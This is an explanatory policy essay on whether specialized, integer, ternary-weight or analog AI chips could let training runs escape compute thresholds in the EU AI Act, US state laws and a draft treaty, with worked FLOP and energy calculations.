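# Could specialized AI chips undermine compute thresholds?

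## Compute thresholds, AI chips and the worry about specialized hardware

A compute threshold is a rule that takes effect once an AI model, a chip or a group of connected chips passes a stated amount of computing power. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations for training a single model. A US executive order of October 2023 set another at 10^26, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. US export rules limit chips, and some proposed treaties would limit data centers.

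Policymakers wrote these rules with data centers full of GPUs (graphics processing units, programmable parallel processors first made for computer graphics) or similar chips in mind. Nearly all large AI models are trained in such data centers. The worry is that someone could train a dangerous model on different hardware, such as a chip built for one narrow task or a machine that computes with light. The rules might then not cover the machine, or they might cover it but nobody would notice it.

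### Counting operations

Training a neural network means feeding it data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are additions or multiplications in the number format computers use for fractions and very large values. A FLOP count is a total, while FLOP/s is a speed, and people often confuse the two. Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate the difference in *Training Compute Thresholds* with an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week of running.

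For a language model there is a shortcut, which *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) credits to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments into which developers split the training text. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains the factor of 6 in the formula. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Training then runs backward through the network to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the formula to a list of published models. One of them, Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is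 about a sixth of the European threshold and a sixtieth of the former American one.

The estimate is rough. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) puts the true factor between 5 and 8 for most models. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, *ÜberWeb* counts only the active ones. But Heim and Koessler report that the compute behind leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and an error of a third hardly matters at that rate.

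More importantly, the formula has no term for the chip. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated AI research, likewise notes that its own FLOP count does not depend on the hardware or on how fast the program runs. Training the same model on the same text takes about the same number of operations on a slow chip as on a fast one.

The total can also be calculated from the hardware. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act list both an architecture-based approach, which uses details of the model as the formula above does, and a hardware-based approach, which uses the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. The hardware-based approach could fail for an unfamiliar machine, because there may be no agreed way to state its speed. The architecture-based approach would still work, as long as the model has parameters and tokens to count.

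### Why governments count compute at all

Regulators use training compute as a stand-in for a model's capability. Heim and Koessler argue that more training compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with more capability, and more capability with more risk. The first link is the firmest. Researchers have measured it in "scaling laws", curves that show a model's error falling smoothly as compute rises. The later links are weaker, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy and want thresholds used only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

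Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, however, that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took less than 10^23 operations to train. A narrow model with dangerous biological skills could be trained on ordinary GPUs and stay below any threshold meant for chatbots.

Regulators tolerate this because the alternatives are harder to handle. A developer can calculate training compute before the run starts, but can't test capabilities until there is a model. The Commission's stated reason, which the news site PPC Land quotes in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, is that the figure combines model size and amount of data into one number that is fairly easy to estimate. Sastry and colleagues add that chips are physical objects, so they can't be copied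 freely as algorithms and data can. Large numbers of chips draw conspicuous amounts of power (20,000 of Nvidia's H100s need more than 25 megawatts), their owner can stop others from using them, and very few companies can make them.

That last argument is the one most exposed to a change in hardware.

### Three kinds of threshold, and what a better chip does to each

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that an international agreement can set its threshold in total FLOP, in FLOP/s, or in other units such as the one in US export rules, and that it must also specify which types of chip it tracks. Existing and proposed rules apply these units to three different things.

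A training-compute threshold, such as the 10^25 or 10^26 figure, applies to one model and counts all the operations that went into it.

A cluster threshold applies to chips that work together. The revoked US order also set one, requiring owners to report any cluster in a single data center with a speed above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough links between the machines. Reaching that speed would take around 100,000 H100 chips running at their peak.

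A chip-performance threshold applies to each chip individually. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes US export controls as limiting the "total processing performance" of chips that companies may sell to certain regions.

Rules can combine a compute threshold with hardware monitoring. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime in which states ban training above a set compute total and move every cluster above a certain size into a monitored data center, so that nobody has to rely on a developer's own report of the total.

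Suppose a chip is ten times as fast as an H100 but draws the same power and has the same hourly price. For an ordinary run, Sastry and colleagues give figures of 990 trillion FLOP/s per H100, of which developers achieve perhaps 30%, and $5.60 per chip-hour. The calculation below uses these figures for a training run of 10^26 operations.

| | H100 | Imagined chip, ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
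| Operations | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Chip-hours | 94 million | 9.4 million |
| Time on 20,000 chips | 195 days | 20 days |
| Electricity, before cooling | 119 GWh | 12 GWh |
| Rental cost | $520 million | $52 million |

(Heim and Koessler, with a much lower rental price, put the ordinary run at $70 million. The ratio between the columns is what counts.)

The first row stays the same, so a model that crossed the training threshold on H100s also crosses it on the new chip, and its developer has the same legal duties. Everything below that row shrinks, and those quantities made the run expensive and easy to see. According to Heim and Koessler, the amount of computing a dollar buys from AI GPUs has doubled about every 2.1 years, which already brings more and more actors within reach of any fixed threshold. A tenfold jump in computing per dollar equals about seven years of that trend, and a single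 developer might get it all at once.

Whether a cluster threshold still works depends on its units. If the rule counts operations per second, 10,000 of the new chips trigger it where 100,000 H100s did before. A cluster with the same capability falls below the threshold if the rule counts chips or megawatts. A chip-performance threshold has the opposite bias, since a faster chip reaches the limit sooner. However, a chip that is good at AI but scores poorly on the official measure could fall below that limit.

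Algorithmic progress and distributed training also weaken compute thresholds, but they do so on any hardware and are separate problems from specialized chips. By the estimates Barnett collects, algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Distributed training splits one run among many small sites.

### From general chips to single-purpose ones

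Chips vary in how specialized they are. The CPU, the central processor of an ordinary computer, is the most general. It can run any program but does relatively few things at once. A GPU gives up some flexibility to do the same operation on thousands of numbers in parallel. Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) is more specialized. Its designers left out graphics functions and built it around multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. Some chips are narrower still and are designed for a single model architecture, such as the transformer behind today's language models. The most specialized chips have one finished model built into the silicon. The TPU and the chips more specialized than it are all ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), the engineering term for chips designed for one kind of task.

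At each step of specialization, the designer removes circuitry that lets the chip do other things and uses the space and power for arithmetic. The most specialized chips, which have a fixed model built in, cannot be used for training because training changes the model's parameters.

Today's AI GPUs are already partly specialized. The A100's 312 trillion FLOP/s is the speed of its tensor cores, units that Nvidia added for multiplying grids of 16-bit numbers. The chips that the rules cover therefore already include some of the gain from specialization. Specialization also helps regulators. BlueDot Impact's *Primer on AI chips* argues that AI chips are specialized enough for governments to regulate them while leaving most computer chips alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

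Optical, analog, quantum and brain-inspired ("neuromorphic") machines differ from the GPU in how they compute. That is separate from how narrow their task is, so they do not belong on this line.

One practical distinction for all of this hardware is between training a model and inference, which means running a model that has already been trained. Inference takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, the figure *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) uses, compared with 6 for training. The gap in total effort is far wider, because training works through trillions of tokens in one connected job. Barnett's figures are 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train a leading model and a handful to run it. A training chip also has to hold intermediate results for the backward pass and exchange updates with thousands of others, while an inference chip can do without most of this. In line with this difference,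 *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists GPUs and TPUs as the usual hardware of frontier AI and mentions ASICs for inference. A spectacular result from an inference chip is therefore weak evidence about training. The distinction may become less clear, however, because "reasoning" models get better when they run for longer. Barnett warns that inference itself might need monitoring if longer runs ever bring these models to a dangerous level.

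The other distinction is between designing a chip and making it. Most chip companies send their designs to a foundry, a factory that manufactures chips for other companies. For the most advanced chips, this is mainly TSMC in Taiwan; its only competitors as of 2023 were Samsung and Intel, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Most AI training chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory mounted right beside the processor, which only a few suppliers make. A company with an unusual chip design still depends on these foundries and memory suppliers.

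### Four claims that must all be true

The popular version of the worry, found in a project from a 2024 AI Safety Fundamentals course, is that rules based solely on compute or cost will quickly become obsolete or insufficient as AI hardware becomes more efficient. The table above shows why efficiency alone would not have that effect. Four conditions must all hold for specialized hardware to undermine a threshold.

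1. **The rule misses the hardware.** Its wording leaves out the chip, the cluster or the kind of operation, or else officials cannot detect a run that the wording covers. The evidence is in the legal texts. A law that counts only floating-point operations, for instance, raises a question about chips that work in whole numbers. Heim and Koessler avoid it by counting operations of every type.
2. **The hardware can train a dangerous system competitively.** It has to handle training at full scale, at a cost and speed that compare well with the GPUs the same actor could buy, rent or smuggle. This is a matter for engineering analysis, for the record of chips now in use and for laboratory results.
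3. **The actor can design and obtain it.** Someone has to pay for the design, find the engineers, and get a foundry and memory makers to deliver thousands of units. Cost models bear on this, as do the history of custom chips in other industries and the controls on factories.
4. **Nobody corrects the rule in time.** Chip design takes years, and rules can change in months. The best evidence is what happened when companies designed chips to fit under US export limits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges that the October 2023 revision of those limits appears to have covered the relevant chips, after which smuggling took the place of legal workarounds.

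These claims are in tension. The more a chip differs from a GPU, the more likely a rule written for GPUs is to fail to cover it, but the less likely the chip is to train a large model well or to be made on an existing production line. A chip that differs only modestly from a GPU is more likely to meet those two conditions, but the rule is also more likely to cover it. However, there are many candidate designs and only one has to succeed, so a low estimated probability for each does not quite settle whether specialized chips could undermine compute thresholds.

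### What the literature has said so far

Researchers have written very little about this worry, considering how much policy relies on compute. Sastry and colleagues discussed it early on, in a footnote. They accept that dramatically better hardware would change aspects of AI development, but they think quantum computing is probably distant and poorly suited to training, and that optical computing is mostly speculative. They consider neuromorphic chips useful mainly for inference and likely to still need the silicon supply chain in the short term. They conclude that new hardware might be more efficient, but developers would still need computing power.

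This is a reasonable forecast for early 2024, but it answers a narrower question than the one at issue, because developers may well keep needing compute that the rules fail to count. The footnote also omits the more ordinary case of a digital chip specialized for transformers. Elsewhere, Sastry and colleagues cite "more specialized architectures" as one reason a dollar buys more operations each year. They treat specialization as gradually lowering the price of compute and so making it harder to govern, and they recommend that regulators review their thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year.

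Barnett considers a different possibility, a new way of manufacturing AI chips without giant factories. This would weaken monitoring more than any new chip design, because inspectors could no longer track where new chips come from by watching a few plants. Barnett calls it speculative and unlikely in the near term because new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. That reasoning applies to new manufacturing methods, not to new chip designs that existing factories could make.

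Ansari's survey rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI, from power monitoring to remote off-switches, by how ready they are. It lists as a limitation that it does not systematically address neuromorphic, quantum or optical hardware, and it refers readers to *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) for the neuromorphic case.

That paper makes the case most boldly. Kashif and colleagues call compute thresholds "inapplicable" to neuromorphic chips, which compute with sparse electrical spikes, and warn that export controls may not cover such chips at all. Their main evidence is IBM's NorthPole, a brain-inspired processor. Sixteen NorthPole cards ran a 3-billion-parameter language model, producing about 73 times as many tokens per second per watt as an H100.

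The comparison is uneven because the H100 handled one request at a time, which leaves most of a GPU idle, while the NorthPole system handled 28. More importantly, the test measured inference on a small model. By the 2-operations rule, a model of that size needs around 6 billion operations per token on either machine, so the energy saving doesn't change the count, as with any efficient chip. Kashif and colleagues also define FLOPs as operations *per second* while discussing laws that limit total operations, and this confusion accounts for part of the supposed gap. Their concern about export rules is better founded, since those rules do measure the speed of individual chips. But they report no large training run on neuromorphic hardware, and without one, the argument that a dangerous model could be trained without triggering the rules still lacks support for its second claim.

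## What laws and draft treaties count

Checking whether a rule's wording leaves out specialized hardware is easier than checking the rest of the worry. The American state laws and the most detailed draft treaty cover more of this hardware than people commonly assume. The EU's AI Act, read literally, has a small but real gap. Every text is at least somewhat hard to apply to a machine that performs no countable operations.

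### The statutes

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Article 3 defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", wording that also appears in Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition*. The definition describes a floating-point number as a whole number of fixed length multiplied by a power of a fixed base. In base ten, for example, a computer could store 6.02 × 10^23 as the digits 602 and the exponent 21, although real chips use powers of two.

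Floating-point numbers of any width, from 32 bits down to 8 or fewer, fit this description. A plain integer format such as INT8 has no exponent, so a chip that only multiplies INT8 numbers appears to perform no floating-point operations.

However, nobody applies the definition word for word, even to GPUs. Copying a number into memory is an "assignment", but developers leave this copying out of their totals. The definition also dates from 2024, and an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), followed in July 2026 with the stated aim of simplifying the Act's implementation.

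California's SB 53 avoids the integer problem by counting both integer and floating-point operations. It applies to general models whose training took more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

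New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on March 27, 2026, which follows California's law closely, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York also counts later training, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The first version referred to "computational operations", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) interprets as floating-point operations. Read literally, the old phrase was arguably the broadest of all, because it named no number format.

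Executive Order 14110, the revoked US order, had already used the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" for both a model's total and a cluster's speed. Neither state copied its lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

### How the Commission counts

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines settle much of what the Act leaves open. They do not bind developers, and authoritative interpretation of the Act is reserved for the EU's Court of Justice. But only the Commission enforces these parts of the Act, and it intends to follow the guidelines when it does.

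Under paragraph 125, developers count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". An 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one, so developers can't lower their total by switching to a narrower format. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) make the technical case for this rule in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Halving the precision typically doubles a chip's speed, but a model trained at 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations at 16 bits. The plain count is therefore a better guide to capability than a count weighted by bits. This may not hold at one or two bits per number, where equal counting probably overstates what the model can do, but a regulator can tolerate an error in that direction.

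It is unclear whether paragraph 125 covers integer operations. "All operations" suggests that it does, but "floating-point precision" suggests that the drafters were not thinking about integers. The Commission's reason for using compute is that it reflects model size and the amount of data. Neither depends on the number format, which favors the broader reading. A developer could still cite the Act's definition to argue that integer operations don't count.

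The hardware-based method covers unusual chips such as custom ASICs, because paragraph 126 refers to "GPUs or other hardware units". The formula requires the chip's speed in FLOP/s. If nobody can state that speed, the developer may use any other method that it judges accurate to within 30%.

Rules on synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, also matter for specialized chips. Generating this text is inference, which the narrowest chips are suited to, and a count limited to the training cluster would miss that compute. The European Commission counts it unless the data is publicly accessible, and it also counts the compute used for discarded output. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

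Counting the compute used to generate training data can put a model over the threshold. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 operations. One trillion of those tokens came from another model of the same size, which generated ten trillion, of which the developer kept the best tenth. At 2 operations per parameter per token, generating the ten trillion took 2 × 10^24 operations. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold regardless of which chips generated the tokens.

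Erben and colleagues had advised against counting reusable synthetic data. They compare it to human-written text, which requires no compute, and point out that an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a given dataset. The Commission could hardly follow this advice, because a recital of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. It did exclude the training of a "parent" model from which a smaller one learns by distillation, the training of auxiliary models, and experiments whose results the developer discards. The California definition does not mention synthetic data, but it includes reinforcement learning, which covers much similar work.

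### A factor of 0.16

The usual formula multiplies 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth above the European threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 could fall as low as 0.16 for BitNet, a design in which each parameter takes one of only two values, or one of three (−1, 0 and 1) in later versions. The same model would then count as 3.2 × 10^23 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

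The figure of 0.16 is wrong. If it were right, a change of number format could take almost any current model out of the law. The figure comes from a footnote about energy. For a model of 30 billion parameters, the footnote gives 7.66 picojoules for the operations of an ordinary 16-bit transformer and 0.20 for those of BitNet. The ratio is 38.3, and 6 divided by 38.3 is 0.16. But an addition counts as one operation however little energy it uses. The footnote also presents the result as a formula for inference, although the 6 it starts from is the training factor. In the main text, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations that the hardware actually performs, which would not involve the 0.16.

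To train such a model, the program described in the original BitNet paper (Wang et al., 2023) keeps a high-precision copy of every weight. It rounds the copy to the permitted values whenever the model processes text, calculates the gradients (the direction in which each weight should change) in high precision, and applies them to the copy. It needs the copy because one training step changes a weight by far less than the gap between two permitted values. An ordinary GPU still performs all the multiplications, so the operation count stays at about 6 per parameter per token.

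A chip built for such models could skip some of them. Instead of multiplying by a weight of −1, 0 or 1, it can subtract, do nothing or add. That cuts two operations per parameter to one in the forward pass and in the part of the backward pass that sends the error signal back through the weights. The rest of the backward pass multiplies error signals by the model's intermediate results, neither of which is limited to three values, so it still takes two operations per parameter. The factor becomes 4, or somewhat less if many weights are zero, and the example model comes to 8 × 10^24 operations.

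A lawyer could go further and argue that the forward pass runs on integers and so falls outside the AI Act's definition. The factor would then be 3 and the total 6 × 10^24. Both totals are below the threshold, so the loophole exists. But for this design it reduces the compute that counts by a factor of two at most, compared with the factor of 38 suggested by the energy figures. The compute used to train leading models doubles in about half a year.

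Erben and colleagues also recommend that developers report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate. The two usually agree within a factor of 2, and a difference of more than tenfold would be evidence of a false report. If a developer trained on GPUs but used the factor of 0.16, its two estimates would differ about 38-fold.

### A draft treaty with wider definitions

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to the development of AI that far exceeds human ability. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The example model would be illegal at its true count of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but would need only approval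 and monitoring if counted at 3.2 × 10^23.

The draft treaty counts either the total operations, in whatever format the chip uses, or the equivalent number in 16-bit floating point (FP16), whichever is higher, so integer operations count. But it doesn't define "equivalent". The word may mean weighting operations by bit length, as US export rules do. A 32-bit operation would then count as two and an 8-bit operation as half, but the "whichever is higher" clause would raise the 8-bit operation back to one. Or it may mean the number of operations an FP16 machine would need for the same training run. Training a model with three-valued weights would then count in full on any chip, and even training on an analog machine would have an operation count. The second meaning is much better for this purpose, and adding one sentence to the treaty would make it the definition.

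Scher and colleagues define AI chips broadly too. They list GPUs, TPUs and "other AI accelerators", and include hardware designed for another purpose that can be repurposed. But they limit the definition to "advanced computer chips", which are made with processes of 28 nanometers or finer. Factories have offered 28-nanometer production since about 2011. An optical or analog chip from an older production line would not be an AI chip under the treaty, however well it trained models. Its owner would still be subject to the ban on large training runs, which applies regardless of the chip used, but the treaty's chip tracking and sales controls might not apply.

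The commentary covers more chips than the article does. In it, Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from others and say they rely on a cluster's total capacity instead. Under their approach, chips that can train or run AI need monitoring if together they exceed the limit. Removing the article's minimum manufacturing standard would bring it into line with the commentary, but inspectors could then no longer ignore the many older factories.

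The cluster limit is 16 H100-equivalents. Any larger group of chips that shares a site or has fast enough links must be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running in 8-bit precision at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. The cluster limit therefore makes the training limit hard to break in secret, provided that a chip's official speed reflects its real speed. If a specialized chip trained models ten times as fast as its rating implied, an unmonitored cluster could complete a banned run in about 73 days.

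The draft partly guards against this with a second test, which also requires monitoring if a cluster's accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. If a chip had a tenth of the H100's official speed and 192 gigabytes of memory, an owner could keep 160 of them unmonitored under the speed test alone, but the memory test would require monitoring at seven. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, a treaty version of the same text on the website of a book by the institute's leaders, has only the speed test and would leave all 160 unmonitored. The memory test is a simple safeguard that helps because training a large model takes a lot of memory on nearly any digital design.

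Broad definitions burden more people as hardware improves. Scher and colleagues defend the limit partly by noting that 16 H100s cost around $500,000, so hobbyists rarely own that many. A chip with ten times the speed per dollar would cut the price of the same capacity to $50,000, which many small companies and some individuals could afford.

The draft's strongest measure against new hardware is a restriction on research into more powerful or more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. This would close most of the gaps above, but it would also halt normal engineering at every AI chip company. Governments would probably not accept that because of specialized chips alone, and Scher and colleagues do not ask them to. They justify the restriction by the danger of superintelligence, and they call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea".

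### Three hypothetical machines

The texts differ most clearly in three hypothetical cases: a system that trains entirely in whole numbers, a chip built for models whose weights take only three values, and an analog device that computes with continuous quantities such as voltages.

| Text | Integers only | Three-valued weights | Analog, no discrete steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, read literally | Outside | Inside, with a count up to half as large | Outside |
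| Commission guidelines | Probably inside | Inside, with a somewhat lower count | Inside if the Commission counts by architecture |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Inside | Inside, with a somewhat lower count | Probably outside |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Inside | Inside, with a somewhat lower count | Probably outside |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Inside | Inside, perhaps at the full count | Inside if "equivalent" means the same training run |

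Integer arithmetic is less clearly outside the AI Act than it appears in the table. Practical integer schemes usually attach a shared scale factor to each block of numbers. If that factor is a power of two, each number is a whole number multiplied by a power of a fixed base, which is nearly the Act's description of a floating-point number.

An integer-only model that escapes the compute count can still fall under the Act. The legal condition is that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Reaching the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them, so the European Commission can designate a model that meets the condition without triggering the presumption. But the developer would have no duty to notify the Commission, which notes that only the compute thresholds trigger that duty until it adopts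 further criteria. Officials would have to identify the model themselves.

The analog case is harder to fix by interpretation. California's wording does not help, because a voltage is neither an integer nor a floating-point number. An analog device normally works alongside a digital processor, whose operations would count, but the processor might do only a small part of the arithmetic. The European Commission's architecture-based formula, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, comes closest to an answer. An official could insist on counting the operations a digital machine would need. However, the guidelines refer to the operations "performed", and the analog device performs none of them. A clause counting the equivalent digital operations would settle the matter in any of these laws.

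### Triggers that do not count operations

Legislators have tried other tests, and specialized hardware would most undermine those based on cost. The first version of the RAISE Act required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). New York was right to drop that test, because it would have covered the $520 million run on H100s in the earlier comparison but missed the $52 million run on the faster chip, although both produce the same model.

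Cost tests still have some merit because they are easy to understand and spare developers without much money. Erben and colleagues consider them feasible but see little to gain. The dollar figure needs constant revision as computing gets cheaper, and nobody agrees on whether it should include salaries and failed experiments. One part of New York's first version is worth reconsidering. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of at least $5 million. That rule would have caught some models that the European exemption for parent models lets through.

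California and New York now impose their heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This test doesn't depend on which chips a developer uses, but it misses the kind of company that raises the concern, a newcomer whose only advantage is cheap custom hardware. In California, such a company would still have to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to write and follow a safety framework. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings, as reproduced in AGORA's copy, that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in the future and that this may call for more legislation.

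Capability tests do not depend on the hardware used. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This power is the best backstop in any of the laws because it covers integer chips, analog devices and machines that nobody has thought of yet. But it applies only after training, and Erben and colleagues add that test scores depend on how the questions are worded and that a developer can train a model to underperform. The developer of a designated model may also ask for a reassessment after six months.

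Erben and colleagues also propose using benchmark scores to check declared compute figures. A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute would prompt an investigation. This could catch hidden training on unfamiliar hardware. Their other ways of finding undeclared runs, such as customer records from cloud companies, maps of known clusters and reports of large GPU sales, would mostly miss a private building full of custom chips. But a developer with a better algorithm would look as suspicious as one that had underreported its compute.

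The European and Californian rules don't cover narrow models, because they apply only to models with general abilities. The European Commission gives the example of a weather model trained with 10^24 operations, which does not count as a general-purpose model. A specialized biology model would probably be excluded for the same reason, whether it was trained on GPUs or any other chip. Of the American and European texts, only the revoked order addressed such biology models, through its 10^23 threshold for biological data.

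### Who can change the rule, and how fast

A gap in wording matters less if someone can close it before the hardware arrives. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure and add other indicators through delegated acts, which do not need a new law, and it lists "greater hardware efficiency" as one reason for doing so. This power covers thresholds, benchmarks and indicators, but the definition of a floating-point operation is in another article. The simplest fix is therefore to add an indicator that counts integer operations. Revising the Commission's guidelines would be even easier, and the Commission could do so at any time to say that integer operations count, though the Court could disagree.

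The current pressure on the European threshold is to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26, because the present threshold would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk and would create more cases than officials can examine. They consider three ways to update it. A threshold tied to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of it, adjusts automatically but leaves developers unsure whether the law will apply to them. Reviews at fixed intervals are predictable but may be too slow. They lean toward continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which can react to a breakthrough but leaves companies with some uncertainty. Continuous assessment is the right choice for handling hardware surprises, since a new chip can arrive between scheduled reviews. A threshold tied to the largest known run would be the worst choice, because it relies on regulators knowing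 about the run.

California updates its definitions more slowly. From January 1, 2027, its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, which must pass a new law to adopt them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. These sensible criteria favor keeping a simple count. Orrick warns that nothing guarantees the thresholds will keep pace with training techniques. A yearly review is probably frequent enough to account for new chips, which take years to design, but only if the department knows about them.

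The draft by Scher and colleagues allows the fastest changes. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of its technical body could immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster size or the limits on research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change. The veto protects both countries from an overreaching official, but it also lets a country with a lead in some new kind of chip block a rule restricting that chip. These emergency powers also don't cover the definition of an AI chip. If a capable optical processor came from an old production line, the technical body could cut the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8 overnight and still lack clear authority to track the processor.

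## How much efficiency specialization can add

A gap in a rule does little harm unless someone can build a machine that exploits it and trains large models at a competitive cost. On ordinary digital hardware, a chip designed only for training could plausibly be about twice as efficient as a current GPU. A fivefold advantage would require simpler arithmetic as well as a better chip, and the evidence on digital chips doesn't support a fiftyfold one. The gains are limited mainly because GPUs have already become specialized.

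### Where a custom chip saves energy

A general-purpose processor uses most of its energy on things other than arithmetic. Before it can add two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally (2023) puts the energy used by one CPU instruction at 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), of which adding two 16-bit integers takes 0.032 picojoules. A chip that did nothing but add could skip almost all the rest, which is why custom chips can be thousands of times more efficient than CPUs.

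Using numbers with fewer bits also saves energy. A circuit multiplies two numbers by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. In Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules, while multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2 picojoules.

Moving data often uses more energy than anything else a chip does. Reading a 32-bit number from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit takes 5 picojoules, but reading it from a separate memory chip takes 640, about 170 times the energy of a 32-bit floating-point multiplication. A designer who knows the computation in advance can keep numbers close to where the chip will use them, and can save even more energy by fixing the route they take. In Google's TPU, numbers pass directly from one multiplier to the next, so the chip reads each number once and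 uses it many times.

### What GPUs have already taken

Nvidia reduced the cost of handling instructions by making each one do more work. Its V100 chip of 2017 introduced an instruction that multiplies two small grids of 16-bit numbers, which takes 128 operations. The chip fetches and decodes once for all 128. The table uses energy figures from Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, scaled to an older manufacturing process. (Dally's own percentages for the first two rows compare overhead with arithmetic alone. Here every share is a share of the total.)

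| Instruction | Arithmetic | Overhead | Overhead's share of total | Most that removing it can gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 95% | 21× |
| Four multiplications and additions | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 83% | 6× |
| Grid of 16-bit numbers | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 21% | 1.27× |
| Grid of 8-bit integers | 160 pJ | 30 pJ | 16% | 1.19× |

The last column is 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of energy that goes to overhead. This is the largest factor by which removing all the overhead could improve efficiency. For an overhead of 20%, it is 1.25. In a lecture in Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally put the overhead of the GPUs that Nvidia now ships at about 11%, which limits the gain to about 1.12.

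These figures come from Nvidia and exclude the energy used to move data across the chip and from memory. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured that energy on a B200, the successor to the H100. When the chip multiplied two 8,192-by-8,192 grids of 8-bit numbers, data movement used 17.9% of the energy, including 8 percentage points for reads from the chip's shared cache and 3.8 for reads from the memory stacks. The B200 runs such work at its power limit of 1,000 watts, so a program that needs less energy also finishes sooner. Removing all data movement would therefore improve efficiency and speed by a factor of about 1.2. Liu and colleagues achieved part of this gain with better software alone, which cut total energy by 5.5%.

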